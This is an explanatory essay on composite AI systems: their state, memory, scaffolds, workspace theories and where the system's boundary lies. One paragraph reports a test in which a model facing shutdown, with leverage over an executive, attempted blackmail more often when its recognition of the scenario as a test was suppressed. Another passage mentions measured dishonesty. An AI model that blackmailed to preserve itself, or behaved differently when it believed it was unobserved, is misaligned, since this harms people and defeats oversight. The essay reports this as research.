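# Internal States and Agent-Like Dispositions in Composite AI Systems

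## What a composite AI system is and how it differs from a single language model

A composite AI system consists of one or more language models, memory, tools and a controlling program, all working as one system. Most of the AI products that people use for long tasks have this form. A coding assistant, for example, combines a language model with a file system, a terminal, a record of the conversation and a program that controls when the model is called and what text it receives. Philosophers of mind have also taken an interest in these systems because users routinely describe them in psychological terms. Users say that the assistant "wants" to finish the job, "remembers" last week's bug or "thinks" the test is wrong. Whether such descriptions are true, and what they are true of, depends first on how the parts fit together.

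A component model is a language model that the system calls as one of its parts. The scaffold is the ordinary program around it, which builds the prompts, calls the models, runs the tools and stores the results. In everyday speech, people tend to credit "the model" with whatever the whole product does. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, gives a practical reason to distinguish the two. A language model with access to a calculator will probably answer arithmetic questions more accurately than one without, so someone who wants a mathematics tutor needs to know which of the two systems produced a good score.

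### The language model as a fixed function

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a probability for every possible next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this function as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. Given "To be or not to", a model might put the highest probability on "be". To produce a longer text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The program usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different replies even though the function from text to probabilities stays the same.

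The weights, which are the numbers attached to the neural network's connections, determine the function. Developers set them by training the network to predict the next token in a body of text, often trillions of words long, and then tuning it on sample conversations and human rankings of its replies. The weights do not ordinarily change while the model answers, and everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same weights.

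Activations are the numbers the network computes between receiving a text and producing the probabilities. In a transformer, the dominant design, each token starts out as a generic list of numbers (a vector), and each layer revises that vector using information from the other tokens, through a mechanism called attention. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about "class" to the vector for "it". A different text gives different activations, and the computer can discard them once it has the probabilities.

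Computers keep some of a model's intermediate results for a while to avoid recomputing them. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains, each layer turns the token vectors into queries, keys and values, and the newest token needs the keys and values of every earlier token. The computer stores these keys and values in the key-value cache, which grows with every token. The cache holds nothing that the text does not already determine, though it resembles a memory in that it persists from one token to the next and, in normal operation, every later token depends on it. By a lemma in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026), each entry is a deterministic function of the tokens up to that point, given a fixed model and a deterministic computation. The experiments in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) support this. They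 rebuilt the cache entries with zero error in six models from four families, and accuracy and prediction scores were exactly the same with and without a stored cache. Real servers can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the result can be slightly less exact in practice.

The context is the text that a model receives for one call, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and retrieved notes. The weights and the context together determine the activations, the cache and the probabilities for the next token. If *f* is the function that the weights define and *c* is the context, those probabilities are *f*(*c*).

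### Adding the parts one at a time

The smallest addition to a language model is a chat history. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its basic programming interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation with every request. The program adds each reply to the conversation and sends the longer version next time. Even a plain chatbot is therefore a small composite system, made up of a fixed function and a program that keeps the history. Developers can also write the earlier replies themselves, in which case the model computes its next reply from a conversation that never took place. Anthropic offers a trial feature that stores the history on its own servers until five minutes after the last request, but each reply still depends on the whole history.

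Tools turn the exchange into a loop. The model's output can contain a request in an agreed format, for instance to run a command or search the web. The scaffold detects the request, carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model produces an output without a request. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls such a system a Language Model Agent and describes the language model as its "executive control centre", which calls on other software to extend its abilities or make up for those it lacks. The term "language agent" has since become common for a composite system that is built around one language model and observes, remembers, plans and acts in a loop.

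A memory store lets something outlast the loop. It consists of files or databases from which the scaffold, or the model by way of a tool, puts text back into a later context. With a store in place, the difference between model and system is easy to write down. Let *m* be the contents of the store, *x* the new input and *y* the model's output at step *t*. Then:

cₜ = B(mₜ, xₜ)

yₜ is drawn using f(cₜ)

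mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Here *B* is the part of the scaffold that builds the context, and *U* is the part that updates the store. The function *f* is the same at every step, but the system can respond differently to the same input on Monday and on Friday because *m* has changed in between, partly through the model's own earlier outputs. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, a 2024 framework that Trott summarises, sorts the stores by analogy with human memory. In his summary, the weights and the engineers' code are procedural memory (knowing how), a searchable database is closest to semantic memory (knowing that), and the intermediate text a model writes while working out an answer resembles working memory.

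One model can also play several roles. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the main conversation can hand a side task to a subagent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a subagent as having its own context, instructions and permitted tools, and returning only a summary of its work to the main conversation. The search results and logs it read therefore reach the main context only if the summary includes them. If both run on the same model, they share the same weights but differ in what text they receive and what they are allowed to do. If they run on different models, no single *f* describes the system, and the result of a task may depend on which model receives it.

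The most extreme cases are populations of agents whose size and membership change during the work. Anthropic describes Claude Code's agent teams as separate sessions that can message each other directly without going through the lead. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, relays an account from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, of running hundreds of agents at once on a single project, where they wrote over a million lines of code. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. According to Fortune (2026), a special layer of software coordinated the agents and kept their work from becoming chaotic.

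A group of agents uses far more computation than a single agent, and that alone can improve results, so an impressive group result does not by itself show that the group has abilities one agent lacks. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ratio to correct for this, Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S, where Φ_M is the performance of the multi-agent system and Φ_S is the best performance a single agent can reach on the same budget. Only a value reliably above 1 counts as a gain from collaboration. The paper argues that many comparisons in the field do not make this correction. Γ measures success at tasks and does not settle whether the group has goals or beliefs.

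### The generative agents of 2023

Much of the philosophical debate about language agents uses an example whose design is no longer current. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, all run by one language model, gpt3.5-turbo. Each character began as a paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people and lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy. The program split the paragraph into phrases and stored each as one of the character's first memories. Since all the characters shared one set of weights, John and Mei differed only in their stored records and their situations in the game. Park and colleagues note in a footnote that their descriptions of what the characters do are shorthand and do not imply genuine agency.

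The design centres on the memory stream, a long list of records in plain English, each marked with when it was created and last retrieved. The game server reports what a character can see, and the scaffold records it in entries such as "The refrigerator is empty" or a note that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee. The list soon becomes too long for the model's context, and summarising all of it does not help much. When the café owner Isabella was asked what she was passionate about, she gave a vague answer if the model worked from a summary of all her experiences. When it worked from selected records instead, she specifically mentioned planning events and making people feel welcome.

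The scaffold makes the selection by giving every record a score:

score = α_recency · recency + α_importance · importance + α_relevance · relevance

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each hour of game time since the record was last retrieved. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model supplies when the scaffold creates the record; tidying a room got a 2, and asking one's crush on a date got an 8. To measure relevance, the scaffold turns the record and the current query into vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher the closer they are in meaning. It then rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, with every α set to 1. The top-scoring records that fit go into the context. For example, an old record about a quarrel might score 0.2 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.8 for relevance, a total of 1.9. It would rank above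 a record of this morning's breakfast that scores 1.0, 0.1 and 0.3, a total of 1.4. Retrieving the quarrel record also resets its recency, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again.

Reflection adds more general statements to the stream. When the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold gives the model the character's 100 latest records and prompts it for the three most salient questions they could answer. It uses those questions as retrieval queries, then prompts the model for five insights from the retrieved records, each citing its supporting records by number. One such insight was that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The scaffold stores these insights beside the observations, so later reflections can build on earlier ones. Reflections also affect behaviour. When Klaus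 was asked whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he named the neighbour he ran into most often if he had only observations, but with reflections available he named Maria, who shares his interest in research. It is disputed whether such a stored sentence is a belief.

Plans keep a character's day coherent. Without them, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was plausible at each of those times. With planning, the model first drafts the day in five to eight parts, then breaks it into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The plans are also stored in the memory stream. At each step, the scaffold gives the model the latest observations and prompts it to decide whether the character should carry on or react. If the character reacts, the model rewrites the plan from that point.

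To find out which parts mattered, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two days of game time, with some kinds of record switched off. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and TrueSkill, a rating system related to the one used in chess, converted the ranks into scores.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections (full design) | 29.89 |
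| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| A human crowdworker playing the character | 22.95 |
| None of the three kinds of record | 21.21 |

All pairwise differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no records. All four machine versions used the same weights, so the gap of more than eight points between the top and bottom versions comes entirely from what the scaffold put into the context. However, the experiment measured believability to an audience, which requires less than having a mind. It removed access to records only at the interview, after they had built up under the full design, so Park and colleagues think the true differences are probably larger.

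In the same study, the researchers let the town run for two days. They had given Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and Maria a crush on Klaus, and they scripted nothing further. By the end, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party. Isabella's invitation had reached 12 characters, and five of them came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. Retrieval sometimes failed. Tom, for example, was unsure whether there was a party, yet remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there, because the scaffold had found one record and missed the other. Some traits seemed to come from the component model. The characters were stiffly polite and too ready to agree with one another, which Park and colleagues attributed to how the model's developers had tuned it to follow instructions.

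### An orchestrator and its subagents in 2026

Anthropic's Managed Agents service is a well-documented example of a current commercial composite system. Its scaffold, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* calls the harness, runs separately from the sandbox, the isolated computer where code executes. An append-only log called the session records every model call, tool call and result.

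Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* gives the example of a small engineering team of agents. The lead runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and is instructed to delegate code review to one subagent and test writing to another. Both subagents run on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the reviewer's full instructions are "You are a code reviewer." Each agent has its own conversation history, and the lead can return to a subagent later with their earlier exchanges intact. The agents also share one file system, so they can pass information through files as well as messages.

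Park and colleagues wrote their scaffold by hand, whereas in Anthropic's service the model can write part of the scaffold. For larger jobs, the lead writes a program, called a workflow, that runs many agents in phases and passes results from one phase to the next without returning to the lead in between. The developer can also give the lead an advisor, a second model at least as capable as the lead, which receives the conversation so far and returns guidance. With some advisor models, the lead receives the full advice but the developer sees only a placeholder.

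Memory also works differently. Each session starts with an empty context, but a store of text files persists between sessions. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes this store as an ordinary directory inside the sandbox. The scaffold adds a short note to the model's instructions about where the directory is and what it contains. The model then opens and edits the files with the same tools it uses for any other file, so its output determines what is recalled, rather than a scoring formula in the scaffold. Several sessions can share one store, and developers can read, correct or delete its contents directly. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a counterpart to reflection in which a scheduled process reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and curates the memories.

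### A running example

An invented system, much simpler than these, is enough to raise the philosophical problems. It maintains a free program for reading calendar files, and it has three component models from different developers and one shared notes file. Each morning the scaffold gives the planner model the notes file and the list of open bug reports, and the planner returns a list of tasks. For each task, the scaffold gives the worker model the task, the relevant code and the notes file, and the worker edits the code and runs the tests. The checker model then receives the proposed change and the notes file, and accepts or rejects the change. Any of the three models can add a line to the notes. The scaffold discards the context after every call.

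Suppose the worker removes support for an old file format, users complain in the bug reports, and the checker, while reviewing a repair, adds a line to the notes: "Keep the 2009 format working; people depend on it." The planner then stops scheduling work on dropping the format, the worker writes new code around it, and the checker rejects changes that would break it. This continues for months, even though the models' weights haven't changed and no context has lasted longer than a single call.

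An observer would probably say that the system is committed to supporting the old format. Whether that is true depends partly on what the internal states of such a system are. They could be the line in the file, the activations inside the worker during a call, something in the weights, or a combination of these. It also depends on whether those states govern what the system does, or whether the line only accompanies behaviour that would have occurred without it. If there is a governing state, it is unclear whose it is, because the checker produced the line, the planner and the worker act on it in calls that share no context, and the file belongs to none of them.

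## What makes something an internal state that governs behaviour

To compare a line in the calendar system's notes file with the activations inside its worker, we need a definition of state that does not depend on what the state is made of. Automata theory, the mathematical study of abstract machines, provides such a definition.

### State as a summary of the past

In automata theory, two histories leave a machine in the same state if it would then respond in the same way to every possible sequence of future inputs. For example, a drinks machine that charges three coins is in the same state after receiving two coins as after receiving five coins and dispensing one drink. In both cases it holds two coins of credit, and one more coin produces a drink. A machine with one coin of credit is in a different state, because the next coin produces nothing.

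When a machine behaves partly at random, the definition compares probabilities. Histories *h* and *h′* leave it in the same state if, for every sequence of future inputs *w* and every sequence of outputs *o*:

P(o | h, w) = P(o | h′, w)

The state is the part of the system that, together with new input, determines the probabilities of its future behaviour. For the calendar system, let *n* be the notes file, *r* the program's code and *x* the day's bug reports. For simplicity, suppose that the planner sets one task a day and that new notes take effect the next morning. The sign ~ means that the left side is drawn at random from the probability distribution on the right.

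taskₜ ~ f_P(B_P(nₜ, xₜ))

changeₜ ~ f_W(B_W(nₜ, rₜ, taskₜ))

verdictₜ ~ f_C(B_C(nₜ, changeₜ))

(nₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁) = U(nₜ, rₜ, taskₜ, changeₜ, verdictₜ)

The functions f_P, f_W and f_C are the planner, the worker and the checker, and each *B* builds the context for one of them. Each function's output can include a line for the notes. The update *U* adds these lines to the notes file and, if the checker accepted the change, applies it to the code.

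Each morning, the state is the pair (n, r). Someone who knows the notes and the code cannot predict the system better by learning who wrote which line or what the worker's contexts contained last month. If a human maintainer had typed the line about the 2009 format, the system would be in the same state. By midday the state also includes the task that the planner has set and any change still waiting for the checker, which the scaffold holds in its variables.

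If the definition is applied strictly, almost every difference in the notes counts as a difference of state. Even replacing "people" with "users" changes the tokens and so shifts the models' probabilities slightly. A usable classification therefore needs a tolerance. For example, it could treat two histories as equivalent if their probabilities differ by no more than one percentage point for any future input. The drawback is that A can then be equivalent to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart to be equivalent.

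The parts of the system that might carry a state differ in how long they last and in what reads them.

| Carrier | How long it lasts | What reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until a developer installs another version of the model | Every call to that model |
| Activations | Within one call | Later layers and, through attention, later token positions |
| Key-value cache | Usually one call | The attention mechanism, at each new token |
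| Context | One call | The model that receives it |
| Scaffold's variables, such as the current task | Until the day's work is finished | The scaffold, which copies some of them into prompts |
| Notes file | Until someone or something edits it | All three models, through their contexts |
| Program code and its tests | Until a later change | The worker and the test program |

The fixed weights are the same whatever the system's history, so they belong to the machine's design more than to its state, unless a developer replaces the worker with a newer model during the project. The activations and the cache add nothing to the state because the weights and the context determine them, but they can still help cause behaviour. Similarly, a domino in the middle of a row falls only because the first one fell, but the last one would not fall without it.

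For chat assistants, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking where a piece of information is stored and reused instead of asking "does the model remember me?" For a composite system, the answer does not establish how much influence the stored information has.

### Telling a governing state from a record

Some states influence very little of a system's behaviour. Suppose the scaffold logs every call, and a maintainer can ask the system for a copy of the log. Two systems with different logs would answer that request differently, so they are in different states, even if the log has no effect on the code they write. If nothing could ever read the log, it would not be part of the state.

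A state governs behaviour if intervening on it, which means setting it directly and leaving the rest of the system as it was, changes behaviour systematically across many situations. Observation alone cannot identify a governing state, because a log that nothing reads can match the system's behaviour perfectly. Millière and Buckner make the same distinction for activations. Researchers can often decode information from a model's activations, but this shows only that the information is present. For evidence that the model uses it, they have to alter it and check whether the output changes. In their example, an experiment on grammar, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations impaired its ability to match verbs to their subjects.

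The same method works on a notes file. Suppose the file contains the line "do not change the public interface", meaning the part of the program that other people's software relies on. An experimenter copies the whole system many times, edits the line in some copies, and gives every copy the same tasks. The figures below are invented.

| What the notes file contains | Runs in which the worker changes the interface |
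|---|---|
| The line as written | 3% |
| No such line | 40% |
| An unrelated line of the same length | 39% |
| The line reversed | 85% |

Deleting the line raises the rate by 37 percentage points, so its presence affects the worker's behaviour. The unrelated line rules out the possibility that any extra text would have had the same effect. Reversing the line raises the rate to well above 40%, so the behaviour also depends on which version of the line the worker is given, but further tests are needed to show whether a note's plain meaning causes the difference. The experimenter would also need to vary the tasks, because a line that made a difference only when a bug report mentioned the interface would govern very little of the worker's behaviour.

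The number of runs matters too, because the worker's output varies from one run to the next. Suppose the worker changes the interface in none of ten runs with the line and in four of ten runs without it. If the line had no effect, all four changes would still fall in the same group about 9% of the time.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a related test for whether a mental state is the "difference-making cause" of an action. The person would not perform the action without the state, and with the state would also perform it in other similar circumstances. The invented worker nearly always passes the second part. It fails the first part more often than not, because it left the interface alone in 60% of the runs without the line. A test based on shifted probabilities is better suited to systems that behave partly at random. List also describes a better-fitting alternative,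 the control variable, which is a quantity whose changes lead to systematic changes in whatever is being explained. In List's view, an AI system controls its actions if at least some of those actions' control variables are representations or goals, and not all of them are at the level of the algorithm.

An intervention can also miss a governing state. Suppose the line about the interface is in two files, and the scaffold puts both into the worker's context. Deleting one copy might raise the rate from 3% to 4%, and an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that the line did nothing, even though deleting both copies would raise the rate to 40%. The calendar system could develop similar redundancy without anyone copying the line. After some months of work around the 2009 format, the code would probably contain tests for it, and a worker that broke the format would fail them whether or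 not the line was still in the notes. The system's commitment, if it has one, would then lie partly in the code, and an experimenter would have to change the notes and the tests together to measure it.

### The argument from statelessness

Some researchers doubt that composite systems have the kind of state that an agent needs. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language model agents "remain ontologically stateless" even with external memory and tools. They reason that the component model keeps no record of one exchange when it processes the next, so during use it has no state transitions in the classical sense, whereas a traditional agent changes state as it operates. In their view, a memory store does not change this, because it only adds text to each query and never updates the model: "Memory is just another form of context." They conclude that any continuity comes from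 how the store is managed, not from the model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) also call language models stateless. *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on privacy, describes agents with a persistent store as "increasingly stateful". These descriptions are compatible, because *PromptPET* is describing the whole agent and not just the model.

Whether the whole inherits the statelessness of its part is another matter, and electronics supplies a counterexample. The output of a logic gate depends only on its present inputs. A NOR gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 0, and otherwise outputs 0. Two of these gates can nonetheless store a bit if the output of each feeds into the other. Gate A receives a reset signal and the output of gate B, and gate B receives a set signal and the output of gate A. While both signals are 0, the pair can settle in either of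 two ways:

- If A outputs 1, then B receives a 1 and outputs 0. A therefore receives two 0s and goes on outputting 1.
- If A outputs 0, then B receives two 0s and outputs 1, which holds A at 0.

A short pulse on the set signal forces B to 0 and A to 1, and A stays at 1 after the pulse ends. The circuit's output then depends on whether the last pulse was on the set or the reset signal, even though the present inputs are the same either way. The stored value is a state as automata theory defines it, and it belongs to the loop, since neither gate has a state on its own.

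The calendar system has the same structure. Each model is a fixed function of its context, and the notes file carries the output of one call into the context of a later one. Two histories that leave different notes produce different probabilities for the same bug reports. The system has state even though memory reaches the model only as context, just as a latch has state even though its memory reaches each gate only as an input. Perrier and Bennett give "the configuration of a circuit at a point in time" as an example of an identifiable state.

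They could answer that the state lies in the file and not in the agent, but whether that is right depends on whether the file is part of the system. They also hold that language model agents have no mental states in the traditional sense. The latch does not refute this, since a drinks machine also has states without having mental ones. The reply rebuts only one argument for their conclusion, that nothing in such a system carries over from one moment to the next.

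Perrier and Bennett also point out that a gate responds to a stored 1 in the same way practically every time, whereas a model's response to a stored sentence is sampled at random and can change with small differences in wording. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, which concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, but Perrier and Bennett report mixed results. They add that retrieval can be noisy and that adding context can dilute the effect of earlier context. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that text defining an agent's identity can be in the context and still be "effectively ignored", because models use long contexts unevenly and the position of a passage matters.

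The system still has internal states, since the definition allows for probabilities, but this variation limits how firmly a state can govern behaviour. At the invented rate of 3% per run, the worker would have about a 95% chance of changing the interface at least once in 100 independent runs. Over months of work, a note could therefore fail to protect the interface even if it strongly affects each run.

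Physical gates are also imperfect, and engineers get reliable memory from them by restoring the signal to a clear 0 or 1 at each gate. The checker can do something similar for the calendar system. If it rejected nine out of ten forbidden changes, the chance of at least one getting through in 100 runs would fall to about 26%. That figure assumes that the worker and the checker make errors independently, which is doubtful when both models read the same note, because if one misapplies its wording, the other may too. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring an agent's stability before, during and after deployment. The intervention test suits this well because an experimenter can repeat it with the note reworded, moved down the file or surrounded by other text, and measure how much of the 37-point effect remains.

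### A workspace built into the scaffold

Several researchers have looked for something more specific than a file that affects behaviour. Global workspace theory, which began with Bernard Baars's work in 1988, describes the mind as many specialised processes working in parallel, with a shared workspace that holds only a little information at a time. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to many of the processes at once. Its supporters offer it as a theory of consciousness, but it is also an account of how a state comes to govern a wide range of behaviour, and that account can be assessed without settling any questions about experience.

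*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2024) applies global workspace theory to the design of language agents. Its version of the theory requires parallel modules whose representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace. Both the modules and the current state of the workspace must influence which representations enter. The workspace must also maintain and manipulate what enters, partly to keep it coherent, and broadcast the results to enough of the modules.

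The characters that Park and colleagues built for Smallville do not meet this standard. Each character kept everything in one memory stream, so it had no clearly separate modules, and nothing had to compete to enter the stream. The only bottleneck was at retrieval.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose rearranging the same components. One module would hold perceptions, a second beliefs, and a third desires and plans. At intervals, a competition function would fill the central workspace with the 10 most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that ranked highest for importance, relevance and recency. The workspace would form plans, choose actions and send the results back to the modules for storage. A second function could remove old items, for instance those that scored below the median for new items.

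If the calendar system worked this way, the line about the 2009 format would have no direct effect on a day when 40 other items outranked it. It would stay in the belief module and govern behaviour only when it entered the workspace, so an experimenter would have to check whether it had done so before concluding anything from deleting it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal is a design, and they report no interventions on a working version. Such tests would be easy to run, because the workspace would contain sentences that an experimenter could remove or replace. They would also be necessary, because even if the scaffold guarantees that a sentence reaches the model, the sentence may not affect the output.

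### A workspace found inside a model

Perrier and Bennett wrote in 2025 that nobody could reliably identify agent-like behaviour at the level of activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a set of activations with several properties of a workspace. They mainly studied the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, and their evidence comes largely from interventions.

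For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change to the vector at one token position, h_ℓ, would alter the vectors in the final layer at the same position and later ones. They averaged these effects over positions and a thousand prompts to get a matrix, J_ℓ. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual conversion from vectors to word scores gives a ranked list of words:

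lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the matrix that turns a final vector into scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The list contains the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average across contexts. Each word has its own direction in activation space, and usually only about 25 of these directions are strongly active in an activation at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations and carries useful content only in the middle layers.

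The researchers measured how strongly an activation pointed along the directions for two words, then swapped the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answered 8, and the word "spider" appeared in its middle layers although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

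A governing state should also have effects across different tasks. The researchers made the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in prompts that called for a capital, a language or a continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer matching the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

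Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space affects a model's answers or merely reflects work done elsewhere in the activations. They found each unstated concept by a separate method and split its representation into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, against 28% for the outside part. When they repeated the second swap while holding the concept's J-space values at their original levels, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect had passed through the J-space. The note in two files calls for the same kind of precaution, holding one carrier fixed while changing the other.

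Their experiment with a Spanish passage shows that the same representation can govern some of a model's behaviour and merely accompany the rest. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish that did not name the language, followed by one of four kinds of task. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates in all four. When they swapped the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French", the model named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers about the language on nearly every trial and left the other two tasks largely unaffected. It therefore makes little sense to call a state governing without specifying which behaviour it governs.

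Other interventions affected higher-stakes choices. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had access to emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout as the model processed the emails. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for a group of such words and ran the scenario 180 times. The model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13. In most of the altered runs, the model still declined to blackmail the executive on ethical grounds, so representing the scenario as fictional was one of several influences on its behaviour.

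The team also trained Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. In later tests, the model's dishonesty score in reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test, about role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, the removal reversed only part of the improvement and made the untrained model worse.

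Some of the readouts have not been shown to govern anything. When the researchers began the model's reply with an option that it normally ranked lower, the word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. The signal had no visible effect on the reply, so describing it as a suppressed objection would go beyond the evidence.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and they think it captures the underlying structure incompletely. Well-practised computations can also bypass the J-space. Without the J-space's strongest contents, the model still did well on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious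 global workspace?*, after several exchanges with one of the researchers, and some of the reported findings came in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

The two workspaces would have different roles in a composite system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's would hold sentences in the scaffold, where they could persist between calls, and an explicit formula would determine which ones entered. The J-space consists of activations inside a component model, and training determined how it works. It can keep a concept active over a stretch of text, but its contents disappear when the call ends, so it could not carry the calendar system's commitment from Monday to Friday. The notes file could carry the commitment, but the file can affect the code only through the models' internal processing during calls.

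An experimenter could study this connection by intervening on both the file and the worker's activations. In one set of runs, they would leave the line about the public interface in the file and remove the corresponding directions from the activations. In another, they would delete the line and add those directions back. If the worker changed the interface about 40% of the time in the first set and about 3% in the second, the line would govern its behaviour through that representation. If the rates stayed at 3% in the first set and 40% in the second, the line would affect behaviour by some other route, perhaps one that the J-lens cannot detect.

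## Where the system ends and what makes it the same system over time

We can apply the automata-theory definition of state only after deciding what belongs to the machine and what counts as its input. If the notes file belongs to the calendar system, the line about the 2009 format is one of the system's internal states. If the system consists of the three models alone, the line is input they read, like a bug report. Intervening on the line cannot settle where the boundary is, because deleting it changes the worker's behaviour by the same amount in either case.

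### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have long argued about a similar boundary in people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

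Clark and Chalmers base their argument on how we explain actions. Inga walks to 53rd Street because she wants to see an exhibition and believes the museum is there. They explain Otto's walk the same way, although he keeps the address in a notebook. We could instead say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and that the notebook says 53rd Street, but he uses the notebook for everything, so this extra step would appear in every explanation of what he does and add nothing. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook says 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the difference between the two men's beliefs lies outside their heads. Two calendar systems with the same weights but different notes differ in the same way.

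Clark and Chalmers consider Otto's case a clear one of extended belief because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information is relevant, can get that information easily, and automatically accepts what he reads. Otto also consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, but they doubt that belief requires this, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If it were required, whether the line counts as the calendar system's belief would depend on whether the checker was conscious when it produced the line.

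The table applies the three main conditions to four things that the calendar system might use.

| Candidate | Consulted whenever relevant | Easy to get | Accepted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes file | Yes, because the scaffold gives it to every model | Yes | Mostly |
| Shared code repository | By the worker, for the current task | Partly, because the scaffold selects the files | The tests mostly, the rest of the code less so |
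| Web page | Only when a model looks it up | Depends on the search and the site | Rarely, if the system is well designed |
| User's replies | Only when the user writes | No, the system has to wait | Requests often, factual claims less so |

The notes file does best, though partly because of how the scaffold works. In Anthropic's service, the model opens its memory files with a tool, so an experimenter would have to count how often it does so before acting on something the files cover. To measure acceptance, the experimenter could plant a false but harmless line and count how often a model acts on it without checking it against the code.

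The system could include the repository's tests but not the rest of its code. Outside contributors also change the code, and the worker's job is to find faults in it, so most of it is material that the system works on. The tests have a different role, because the worker usually revises its change when a test fails.

Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail several of their conditions for most people. It would also be dangerous for the calendar system to accept a web page automatically, since anyone might have planted instructions in it. But if the scaffold fetched the published calendar standard for every task, and the worker always followed it, that page would meet the conditions about as well as the notes do. The conditions depend on how a system uses information, and the information's location matters only when it affects that use.

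A person can in principle count as part of the system. Clark and Chalmers suggest that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could store beliefs for the other. A user who reliably answered the planner's questions about old file formats might store beliefs for the calendar system in the same way. However, most of what users send is new information or a request. If we counted all of it as internal, a bug report would be one of the system's own thoughts, and we could no longer distinguish what the system does from what people ask it to do.

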